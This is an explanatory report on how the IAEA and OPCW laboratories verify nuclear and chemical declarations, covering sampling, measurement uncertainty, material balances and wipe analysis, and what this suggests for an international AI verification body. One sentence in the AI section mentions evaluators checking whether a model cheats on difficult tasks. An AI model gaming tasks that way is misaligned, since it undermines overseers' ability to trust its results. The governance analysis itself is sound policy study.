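# The laboratories and technical staff of the IAEA and OPCW as models for an AI verification body

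## What the two bodies verify without owning weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check whether states keep their promises about nuclear and chemical weapons. The IAEA was founded in Vienna in 1957, and the OPCW in The Hague in 1997. Both send inspectors into reactors and factories that belong to others, collect samples, and have them analysed in their own laboratories or in outside ones they have tested. Neither owns the kind of weapon it looks for. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and AI company executives have discussed a similar body for artificial intelligence. The record of the IAEA and OPCW is some of the best evidence on whether such a body could work without owning what it inspects.

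The IAEA's Statute charged the agency with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that its help did not further any military purpose. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines safeguards as the technical means by which the agency verifies states' commitments. Early safeguards applied to particular shipments. The first, in 1959, covered three tonnes of natural uranium that Canada had supplied to Japan, according to *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the IAEA's bulletin.

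The work grew with the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises to have no nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material (chiefly uranium and plutonium) in its peaceful activities. The five have no such duty, though they let the IAEA pick sites to check from lists they draw up. The agency therefore deals mostly with countries that should have no nuclear weapons, and its inspectors count fuel assemblies and sample powders but rarely deal with warheads.

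The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA. None of the Convention's 193 members may keep chemical weapons, and the OPCW verifies that any member with a stockpile destroys it. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants. DESNZ, the British energy department, administers the Convention in the UK and describes these visits as a first-hand check on a country's yearly declarations.

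Neither organisation can punish a violator. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, stresses that both rely largely on the UN Security Council and national governments to act on what they report. Both also depend on governments for access, and their laboratories cannot help inspectors who are unable to reach a site. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. In November 2026, four Western governments pressed Iran at the agency's board to let inspectors return, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Earlier that month, Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

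### Correct and complete declarations

In both systems, routine verification starts with a state declaring what it has and where, and inspectors then check the declaration, which can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a state declares 500 kilograms of enriched uranium in a single store. If the store holds only 480, the declaration is incorrect, and weighing and sampling the uranium will expose the shortfall. If the store holds 500 but the state keeps another 50 in a building it never mentioned, the declaration is correct but incomplete, and inspectors will not find the other building by measuring the declared uranium, however precisely they do it.

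For its first decades the IAEA concentrated on checking that states' declarations of nuclear material were correct. In 1991 inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a country under safeguards, and soon afterwards the agency found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its nuclear material. South Africa, by contrast, cooperated while the IAEA checked the inventory left by its abandoned weapons programme. In a 1995 report to its General Conference, the IAEA gave these three experiences as the reason for changing the system, and recorded that from 1992 its Board had reaffirmed that safeguards must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. Inspectors began taking environmental samples in 1996, and in 1997 the Board approved a model protocol under which states give the agency more information and access to more places.

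In states with comprehensive agreements, IAEA inspectors now look for diversion of declared material, for undeclared production at declared sites, and for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. According to the agency's glossary, absolute assurance about any of these is impossible, and the aim is to provide "credible assurances".

The OPCW also has to check for undeclared activity. At certain plants that make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, its inspectors verify that the declared quantities are correct and that the plant makes no other chemical on the same list. A member can also request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The inspection can start at 12 hours' notice, and Wasil and colleagues write that the inspected state cannot refuse it.

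### How a sample becomes evidence

A dust sample proves little unless somebody can show where it came from and that nobody tampered with it on the way. IAEA inspectors first wipe their own clothing, so that analysts can later allow for particles the inspectors carried in. They then wipe a surface with a cotton cloth ten centimetres square, bag the cloth separately, pack it with its paperwork, and deliver it by hand or by secure transport. Samples of declared uranium and plutonium travel in special vials inside sealed containers. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container, so they need not be strong. The agency's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap closed over a loop of wire, with unique markings inside that make it hard to swap for a copy. The seals and the record of who held the sample at each stage make up the chain of custody. At the laboratory,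 staff replace the sample's identity with a code, so that the people measuring it need not know where it came from. Other analysts then compare the results with the state's declaration. Finally, as the IAEA describes the process, a group of inspectors and analysts weighs the comparison with everything else the agency knows about the country.

The OPCW's procedure gives the inspected state a larger role in sampling. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the state's own representatives normally take the samples at the inspectors' request and in their presence, and the state may keep a portion of each. Analysis happens on site where possible. If inspectors send a sample away, at least two designated laboratories must analyse it. These are outside laboratories that the OPCW has approved after graded tests, and they return any unused material. The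 OPCW's Director-General is responsible for the sample's integrity.

These rules are slow and fussy, but they are needed because a state facing an accusation has a strong motive to dispute the sample. If the state kept its own portion, it will find it harder to claim that inspectors contaminated theirs. Matching results from two laboratories are also harder to dismiss than a single result.

### A weapon, its material and its design

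A verifier might hold a weapon, a small amount of the controlled material, or knowledge of how to design the weapon, and the treaties treat these three very differently.

Article I of the NPT commits the five nuclear-weapon states not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This makes no exception for an international agency, so none of the five could lawfully give the IAEA a warhead to practise on. Article II commits the other members, including the agency's host, Austria, not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention give up chemical weapons entirely and may not transfer them to anyone.

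The NPT does not ban plutonium or enriched uranium. Article III puts them under safeguards, and Article IV protects members' right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The IAEA can therefore receive both at its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, where samples usually contain grams of uranium and between micrograms and milligrams of plutonium. For planning, the agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium might be enough for one bomb, including losses in manufacture. That is eight million times the amount in a one-milligram sample.

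Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. A laboratory can therefore lawfully hold a gram of the nerve agent sarin to test a detector, but the same gram counts as a weapon if its owner means to put it in a shell.

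The Convention's annex also sets numerical limits for Schedule 1, the list of chemicals under the tightest control. A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. Most production has to take place at one small approved facility. Outside it, a state may make up to 10 kilograms a year at one other site for protective purposes, and other approved sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine is exempt from declaration and inspection. A state may send these chemicals abroad only to another member, normally after 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. These limits apply to states, and the section of the annex that contains them has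 no separate allowance for the OPCW's own laboratory, which is in the Netherlands, a member state.

Design knowledge is the difficult case, at least for nuclear weapons. The NPT has no article on weapon designs. If it covers them at all, it does so through the word "assist". The nuclear-weapon states promise not to assist any other state in making a bomb, and the other members promise not to seek or receive such assistance. Handing over a working design would surely break that promise. Teaching an inspector enough to recognise a bomb component is harder to classify, especially as Article IV commits members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful uses. This is a practical problem for the IAEA, whose safeguards staff come from nearly 100 countries, most of them without nuclear weapons.

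Chemical inspectors face much less of this. States that declare Schedule 1 production must give the OPCW each chemical's name, structural formula and registry number, and in some cases the production method. An analyst has to know exactly what a nerve agent is to find it, and the Convention's drafters plainly expected the OPCW to have that knowledge.

Weapons-free capacity is the ability to analyse evidence about a weapon or dangerous system without possessing one. A laboratory with this capacity can still hold small amounts of plutonium or nerve agent. The amount of design knowledge it needs depends on the weapon.

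### The question for AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from its weights, which are numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts repeatedly during training to improve the program's performance on large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with suitable software and hardware. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Training the largest models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which fill buildings and draw a lot of power, so an inspector would have something physical to count. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might measure how much a model could help a novice make a pathogen, or check whether it cheats on difficult tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level available at the time.

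Building a frontier AI system in order to judge others would be very expensive, and it would make the verifier a competitor of the developers it inspects. A verifier that trains no model of its own might still hold a copy of a developer's weights, or it might test a model that stays on the developer's machines. The nuclear and chemical precedents do not settle which of these is needed, because a laboratory can study a milligram of plutonium that could never make a bomb, whereas a full copy of a model's weights is the working system itself.

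The two bodies also differ in what inspectors may ask of a facility's staff. The IAEA's 1965 safeguards system, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bars inspectors from operating a facility or directing its staff to carry out a particular operation. OPCW inspectors may not operate a facility either, but they can ask its staff to carry out operations for them. Similar rules would constrain AI inspectors more, since an evaluation consists largely of running the model. The need to check that a declaration is complete applies more directly to AI, because a company may describe the model it sells accurately but omit a stronger one that it uses internally.

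The phrase "IAEA for AI" became common in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others had already compared AI with nuclear technology. The phrase has never had one fixed meaning, but Wasil finds that the proposals generally describe an institution that would set and monitor safety standards and spread the benefits of AI, and that some would have it track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium.

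As of December 2026, no international body has a treaty power to inspect AI developers or their data centres. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, but the Act is one bloc's law and does not oblige rival governments to open their own programmes. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. Krawec rated a shared database of public information as highly feasible because independent researchers could start one without permission. The paper gives a low feasibility rating to a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware, which would need a central body with the power to demand it.

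## The IAEA's nuclear material laboratory at Seibersdorf

The IAEA opened its first laboratories in 1959, in the basement of Vienna's former Grand Hotel, which was then its headquarters. A handful of scientists ran a small physics and chemistry laboratory there, with an electronics workshop. In 1962 they moved to a site next to Austria's nuclear research centre near the village of Seibersdorf, about 35 kilometres south-east of the city. Safeguards played little part at first. According to Krippl's brochure *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Laboratories Seibersdorf and Vienna* (c. 2000), the early staff mostly prepared radioactive sources and worked out radiation doses. Even around 2000, many of Seibersdorf's roughly 180 staff worked on crops, insect pests or radiotherapy. The laboratory for nuclear material has run continuously since 1976, according to an IAEA fact sheet (2012).

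The IAEA needs to measure a nuclear plant's material itself as well as audit the plant's own measurements. A government that wanted to divert plutonium could have the plant's books altered to hide the loss, and even an honest operator can own a scale that reads slightly high. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) says the agency's conclusions are credible only if inspectors check declarations with their own observations and measurements.

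Some losses also can't be detected without a laboratory. The IAEA's *Revealing Facts Through Science for Nuclear Verification* distinguishes a gross defect, where whole drums are missing, from a partial defect, where somebody has removed a large part of a drum's contents. Inspectors can usually detect either at the plant. In a bias defect, somebody repeatedly removes a small fraction of the contents, and detecting this takes very precise weighing and chemical analysis.

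Krippl puts independence from any national influence first among the laboratory's essential qualities, followed by anonymous samples, accuracy of 0.1% or better, and results within 60 days. The independence lies in who does the measuring, since member states, including ones with nuclear weapons, have supplied some of the tools. Around 2000, for example, the British government donated a mass spectrometer (a machine that sorts atoms by mass), which a French laboratory modified to handle plutonium.

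In 2012 the staff were still working in a building from the 1970s. The agency replaced it through the Enhancing Capabilities of the Safeguards Analytical Services (ECAS) project, which cost more than 80 million euros. The agency pays for safeguards from its regular budget and extra contributions by members. Builders finished an extension for analysing dust samples early in 2011, and the agency expected the new nuclear material laboratory to be in full operation by the end of 2014, but it took about a year longer. Staff completed the move in 2015 and the project closed that December, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016). The new buildings let the agency handle more samples, use more sensitive methods, and train inspectors and visiting laboratory staff.

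### From a drum of powder to a result

Around 2000, Seibersdorf received between 1,000 and 2,000 samples of nuclear material a year, according to Krippl. The IAEA more recently reported an average of about 600 a year.

Suppose a fuel factory has declared a drum of uranium oxide powder. An inspector picks the drum at random and weighs it with a load cell, a sensor that turns the weight on it into an electrical signal. The factory's staff then take samples of 10 to 20 grams while the inspector watches, and weigh them on the spot. Staff at Seibersdorf weigh the samples again because the powder can oxidise in storage, which changes its weight without changing how much uranium it contains. An analyst who relied on a single weighing might get the uranium content wrong.

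Chemists dissolve part of the sample, typically in nitric acid. This is called destructive analysis because the sample loses its physical form. The alternative, non-destructive assay, measures the radiation or heat that an intact object gives off. It is quicker but usually less precise.

The laboratory has to measure how much of the powder is uranium and what proportion of that uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. (Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass.) To measure the uranium content, chemists titrate portions of about 40 milligrams. They add a reagent of known strength until a change in voltage shows that the reaction is complete, then calculate the amount of uranium from the amount of reagent used.

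For plutonium, the laboratory can use isotope dilution. The analyst adds a known quantity of an isotope that the sample hardly contains, such as plutonium-244, mixes it in thoroughly, and measures the ratio between isotopes. If the analyst adds 1.00 milligram of plutonium-244 and then finds five atoms of plutonium-239 for each atom of plutonium-244, the sample contained

5 × (239 ÷ 244) × 1.00 mg ≈ 4.90 mg

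of plutonium-239. The elegance of the method is that only the ratio matters. If a technician later spills half the solution, both isotopes go in the same proportion and the answer stays the same. In practice the analyst also measures a portion without the tracer, to find the sample's own mix of isotopes and correct for any plutonium-244 that was there already.

A mass spectrometer measures the ratios. In thermal ionisation mass spectrometry, the analyst dries a microgram or less of material onto a metal filament and heats it to between 1,600 and 2,000 degrees Celsius in a vacuum. The atoms come off electrically charged, the machine separates them by mass into beams, and detectors compare the beams' strengths.

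All these instruments must be calibrated against reference materials, which are substances whose composition an authoritative body has certified with a stated uncertainty. The most accurate serve as primary standards. Laboratories use these to calibrate secondary standards, and then the working standards for everyday use. A result is "traceable" if documents connect it to a reference through an unbroken series of calibrations. Seibersdorf cannot do all this work itself, and Krippl names a European institute in Geel, Belgium, among the laboratories that help it characterise reference materials.

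If the drum holds 200 kilograms of powder, of which 87.6% is uranium, it contains 175.2 kilograms of uranium. If 4% of that is uranium-235, the drum contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA compares its result with the operator's declaration and with earlier results from the same part of the plant. A single discrepancy might be chance, but if the operator's figure is slightly higher than the agency's every time, the difference needs an explanation.

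These steps require purified isotopes, skilled chemists and access to the drum, but not a weapon or any knowledge of how to design one.

### How accurate the measurements should be

Two competent laboratories will never get exactly the same result, so the agency uses International Target Values to define how much disagreement is normal. They grew out of a list that a European working group drew up in 1979, and the agency published its first set in 1993. To revise them, IAEA analysts go through more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material, and outside experts review the estimates. China, Russia and the United States took part in the latest revision. The values are goals that an ordinary plant laboratory should be able to reach under normal conditions, and they have no legal force.

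The table gives some of the IAEA's values as relative standard deviations. About two-thirds of results should fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Weighing a drum on a load cell | 0.07% |
| Measuring volume in the main accounting tank of a new, large plant | 0.12% |
| Taking a representative sample of uranium oxide powder (random error only) | 0.2% |
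| Measuring uranium in a pure compound by titration | 0.14% |
| Measuring plutonium by isotope dilution in a glove box | 0.18% to 0.28% |
| Measuring plutonium in dissolved spent fuel with X-rays | 0.94% |
| Taking a representative sample of dirty uranium scrap (random error only) | 10% |
| Measuring plutonium in dilute waste by counting alpha particles | 10% |

For the drum of powder, the relevant errors are those of weighing, sampling and titration. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

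√(0.07² + 0.2² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.25%

That is about 0.45 kilograms of uranium in the drum. Sampling contributes the most, because a scoop of powder may not represent the whole drum. Even flawless chemistry would lower the combined figure only to 0.21%. The problem is far worse for scrap and waste, which can be lumpy or full of impurities, and no improvement at Seibersdorf would help much with them.

The agency also separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error differs each time, so over 400 drums the highs and lows mostly cancel, and a 0.2% error on each drum becomes 0.01% on the total. A systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated scale, shifts every measurement in the same direction, so a 0.1% error on each drum is still 0.1% on the total. Some specialists objected to this split at a meeting on the 2010 edition, because the general international guide to measurement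 uncertainty gives one combined figure. The IAEA's evaluators replied that they could not add up a plant's accounts without the split, and the meeting settled on showing both components and the total.

### One percent of eight tonnes

A large plant's accounts add up thousands of such measurements. Inspectors call the result a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

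A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 8,000, ships out 7,900 and ends with 570, its balance is 30 kilograms short. Any shortfall would be a sign of trouble in a store of sealed, countable items, but the IAEA's glossary describes some discrepancy as normal in a plant full of liquids and powders, because nobody can measure the flows exactly.

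Whether a 30-kilogram shortfall matters depends on the uncertainty of the whole balance. In the 1970s the IAEA set the expected uncertainty at 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 0.2% for enriching uranium. At 1%, the annual balance of a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, so measurement error could easily explain a 30-kilogram shortfall. Yet 30 kilograms is almost four times the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the 8 kilograms that might be enough for a bomb.

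In deciding when to raise an alarm, the agency has to balance the risk of accusing an honest state because of a measurement error against the risk of missing a real diversion. A group of outside advisers worked on this problem for several years and submitted its numbers in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The standard calculation allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires a 95% chance of detecting a real loss.

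If errors follow the usual bell curve, an honest plant's balance will exceed 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the alarm should sound at

1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg.

A real loss of exactly 132 kilograms would set it off only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations. The total is 3.29, usually rounded to 3.3:

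3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

This is 33 significant quantities. The chance of detection falls quickly for smaller amounts. If somebody removed 8 kilograms over the year, the probability of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything. An annual balance therefore provides almost no evidence of whether enough plutonium for one bomb is missing.

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) applied this reasoning to the large reprocessing plant that Japan was then testing at Rokkasho. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the agency's methods, was revisiting a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller had put the detectable loss at Rokkasho at 246 kilograms, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. The agency had once used a relaxed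 goal based on what measurements could realistically detect, but the 1991 inspection criteria no longer included it. Lyman suspected that dropping the goal helped to hide an embarrassing weakness.

The IAEA says the 1% figure reflects what plants could achieve decades ago. Halving it would cut the detectable loss to about 132 kilograms. But to detect a loss of 8 kilograms with the same error rates, the uncertainty of the whole balance would have to fall to 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03% of the throughput. That is smaller than the agency's target uncertainty for any single laboratory measurement of plutonium content, and the balance also includes errors from sampling, tank volumes and waste.

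Lyman also argued that the agency was too afraid of false alarms, since people accept them at airports and a missed diversion could be catastrophic. The argument has some force, but tolerating more false alarms would bring only a limited gain. If the agency accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, the loss it could detect 95% of the time would fall from 264 kilograms to about 200. That is still 25 significant quantities, and the agency would be questioning one honest plant in five every year.

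An AI verifier that audited a developer's total computing time could have the same problem, because a dangerous training run might be a small share of a very large total.

### Shorter periods, cameras and seals

One response is to draw up the balance more often. With monthly balances, the plant handles about 667 kilograms in each period. If the uncertainty stays at 1%, the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kilograms and the detectable loss to about 22 kilograms. This is a large improvement, but the estimate is optimistic because somebody has to measure the plutonium in the pipes and tanks for each balance, and the error in that measurement does not shrink when the period is shorter.

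Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a plant with no missing material has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. To bring the yearly risk back to 5%, the agency would have to raise the monthly alarm threshold, which would increase the detectable loss to roughly 28 kilograms. A thief could also take 2 kilograms a month, enough for three bombs in a year, with little effect on any single month's balance. Inspectors can add the months together to look for a slow loss, but systematic errors add up as well. If all the errors were systematic, the detectable loss over a year would return to 264 kilograms.

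Anyone diverting plutonium has to physically move it, so the IAEA also puts seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, and can install radiation detectors at exits. Even if errors in the accounts could hide the loss of 100 kilograms, the diverter would still have to get the plutonium past this equipment. Unattended instruments also measure material as it moves through a process, and newer software compares sensor data with the operator's declarations. The agency's draft plan for a plutonium fuel plant that Japan is building relies heavily on such equipment, with data transmitted remotely. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the reliability of its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field systems above 99.9%.

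This makes the overall system much stronger than the annual balance, but its strength is harder to quantify because there is no formula like 3.3 standard deviations for the chance that a camera, a seal and a radiation detector will all miss the same theft. The equipment also cannot replace measurement altogether. According to the IAEA's glossary, a broken seal does not prove that anyone removed material, and inspectors ultimately resolve such an anomaly by verifying the material itself. If the material is hard to measure, the original measurement problem remains.

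That happened at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Powder stuck to the inside of its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and by 1994 the plant's accounts were about 69 kilograms short. The operator had installed instruments to measure the stuck powder in place, but their uncertainty was about 15%, or about 10 kilograms. The IAEA therefore could not rule out that somebody had taken enough plutonium for a bomb, although all of the missing material could have been inside the equipment. The agency wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and have the powder analysed chemically. According to Lyman, the operator resisted until a campaign group made the shortfall public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, a sum comparable to the cost of the ECAS project, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kilograms.

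In January 2003 Japan said that the nearby reprocessing plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over its lifetime than the incoming fuel was estimated to contain. Japan later attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 to radioactive decay, leaving 59 unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amounts in waste and casings so exactly. The target values support this doubt because they allow an error of 5% just for taking a representative sample of highly radioactive liquid waste.

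Accounting eventually revealed a loss at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. In 2005 its operator discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months. About 83 cubic metres of liquid had escaped, containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first warning came from the plant's own safeguards department, which noticed eight months after the leak began that the amounts received did not match the amounts shipped. The operator and European inspectors had reported in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully working there. Deliberate diversion would have been harder to detect, because in this case the plutonium stayed inside the plant and nobody had tried to conceal the loss.

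### Taking the laboratory to the plant

Distance also causes delay. The agency's general goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within one month, although it can allow longer in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Around 2000, the laboratory's target was 60 days from the sample's arrival, which was twice as long even without counting shipping time. Plutonium samples must also be shipped under the full international rules for transporting radioactive material, while most uranium samples are exempt from most of those rules.

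At Rokkasho, the IAEA planned a laboratory on the plant's site to avoid shipping large numbers of samples to Austria and to get results sooner. Japanese and IAEA specialists worked out its equipment and procedures together, and both sides provide staff. In 2012 it was analysing around 80 samples a year and could have handled 350 if the plant had been running fully. The IAEA's 2025 report still lists it as a joint operation. Sharing a laboratory with the country under inspection is in tension with Krippl's demand for freedom from national influence, but it gives Japan less reason to dispute the results, because its own scientists help produce them.

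For uranium, the agency can perform destructive analysis at the plant with a portable system called COMPUCEA (Combined Procedure for Uranium Concentration and Enrichment Assay). An analyst prepares the sample chemically, and the instrument then passes X-rays through it at energies just above and just below a threshold where uranium begins to absorb much more strongly. The difference in how much gets through gives the amount of uranium. A separate detector measures the enrichment by counting the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits.

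The agency uses COMPUCEA at enrichment plants to analyse samples of uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed through the centrifuges as a gas. A plant licensed to make reactor fuel could be reconfigured to produce highly enriched uranium for weapons, and inspectors would want to know if that happened well before Seibersdorf could receive a sample and report the results.

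## Wipe samples and the IAEA's network of outside laboratories

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, almost five years late. In its first declaration to the IAEA the following month, the government reported separating plutonium only once, in March 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon site. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. North Korea let the agency have samples of the plutonium and of radioactive material from its older laboratories. According to an account from IPPNW, a physicians' campaign against nuclear war, the analysis that July pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea denied this.

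The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf did part of this work, but it had no rooms clean enough for measuring the faintest traces. By most accounts, the most sensitive measurements came from US Air Force laboratories, whose usual work was detecting foreign nuclear tests. The IAEA's first great success in catching a false declaration therefore depended partly on the armed forces of a nuclear-weapon state.

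The dating method uses radioactive decay. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. When chemists separate plutonium from spent fuel they remove the americium, and from that day it builds up again. After t years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

which gives about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. (Americium-241 also decays, but its half-life is more than 400 years, so the loss is negligible here.) If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in March 1990, every sample measured in July 1992 should have shown a ratio of about 12%.

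If the chemists left some americium in the plutonium, it would look older than it was, and a mixture of two batches would appear to have an age between theirs. But neither leftover americium nor mixing could make plutonium from a single separation in 1990 look as if it came from 1991. Purifying the same plutonium a second time could have that effect, but North Korea had not declared doing that either.

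The ratio shows when somebody separated the plutonium but not how much, because a milligram from a 100-gram batch has the same ratio as a milligram from a 10-kilogram one. Albright writes that the IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Using information from intelligence agencies as well, Albright thought North Korea might have separated between 6 and 13 kilograms. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms.

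Liquid waste from reprocessing would have helped to settle how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The plutonium and waste samples that inspectors had already taken did not match, although samples from the same batch should have. In December 1992 IAEA officials told North Korea's atomic energy minister that they needed to return to a building they had visited in September and take samples below ground. In February 1993 the agency formally demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

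### Collecting the dust

The North Korean samples came from places the government had opened to inspectors. Wipe sampling extends the method to material that nobody has declared. It relies on a premise that Kuhn and Fischer state in *Environmental Sampling Information*, that every nuclear process releases small amounts of the material it handles, however leak-tight the equipment. A government can remove centrifuges from a building in a night, but removing all the dust from the cracks in the floor is much harder.

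Inspectors usually work in pairs with a sealed kit packed in a clean room. One puts on fresh gloves and handles the cloth, while the other holds the bags open and fills in the form. They choose surfaces where dust collects and cleaners seldom reach, such as ledges, pipe tops and ventilation grilles. The inspector presses the cloth over the surface, folds it inwards to trap the dust, and seals it in one bag and then a second. They change gloves before the next spot, because a single particle carried across a room could be attributed to the wrong place. They also take several cloths from each area so the agency can send them to different laboratories and keep one in its archive. In a hot cell, a shielded room for highly radioactive material, the plant's staff take the wipe with remote-controlled arms.

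Staff at Seibersdorf first measure the radiation coming from the unopened bags and scan them with X-rays. The readings help them decide where each cloth goes, because a cloth with a lot of uranium on it could contaminate a sensitive laboratory.

The agency began with enrichment plants and hot cells, and by the end of 1999 inspectors had taken wipes at 81 facilities, according to Kuhn and Fischer. These first samples provided a baseline for the dust from each plant's declared work. If the baseline shows only uranium enriched to 4%, a particle enriched to 20% in a later sample stands out. Results from all the laboratories go into a database that analysts can search by country or type of plant.

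A year before the programme started, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, judged that environmental monitoring could greatly improve the detection of undeclared work at known sites. It expected a significant but smaller benefit in finding unknown sites. To take a wipe, inspectors need a reason to visit a building and permission to enter it.

### What one particle contains

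A sphere of uranium oxide one micrometre across, roughly a fiftieth of the width of a hair, weighs about 6 picograms (trillionths of a gram) and contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. One microgram of uranium, an invisible amount, would make some 200,000 such spheres. Because such small traces could contaminate a wipe, the agency could not analyse wipes in the building where its chemists dissolved grams of uranium powder. In the mid-1990s it opened a separate clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, where the filtered air contains fewer than 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot, whereas ordinary indoor air can contain hundreds of thousands.

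Analysts can test the cloth in two ways. In bulk analysis they burn or dissolve all of it and measure the total uranium and plutonium. This method detects very small amounts but gives only an average. Suppose the cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium, at 0.72% uranium-235, and one particle of the same size at 60%. The average is 0.78%, which looks like slightly enriched uranium and could have many innocent explanations. In particle analysis they measure the particles one at a time, so they would find the one at 60%.

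For years the most sensitive way to analyse individual uranium particles required a research reactor. Technicians embed the particles in plastic and expose them to neutrons, which split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The fragments leave tracks in the plastic, and the densest clusters of tracks mark the particles with the most uranium-235. An analyst picks those out under a microscope and measures them by thermal ionisation, the filament method that Seibersdorf also uses for larger samples. The whole process is slow, and few laboratories can do it.

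Secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) does not require a reactor. The machine fires a beam of ions at the particles, which knocks atoms off their surface. Many of these atoms are electrically charged, and a magnet separates the charged ones by mass. Because the beam can scan a whole plate of dust, the operator can search for particles and measure them with one instrument.

Small SIMS machines cannot easily distinguish uranium from molecules of nearly the same mass. A lead atom joined to an aluminium atom differs in mass from a uranium-235 atom by less than 0.04%, and ordinary dust contains both metals. A small machine can separate the two only by narrowing its beam so much that it loses much of the signal. Large-geometry SIMS (LG-SIMS) uses a much bigger magnet, which separates them while keeping most of the ions. The IAEA installed one in 2011, in the extension it had built for dust samples.

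The machine made the agency less dependent on outside laboratories, which had supplied its best particle measurements before 2011. The agency could now make comparable measurements itself, faster than the reactor method allowed. It could also measure uranium's rare isotopes well. One of these, uranium-236, hardly exists in nature but forms in reactors, so finding it suggests that the uranium has been in a reactor.

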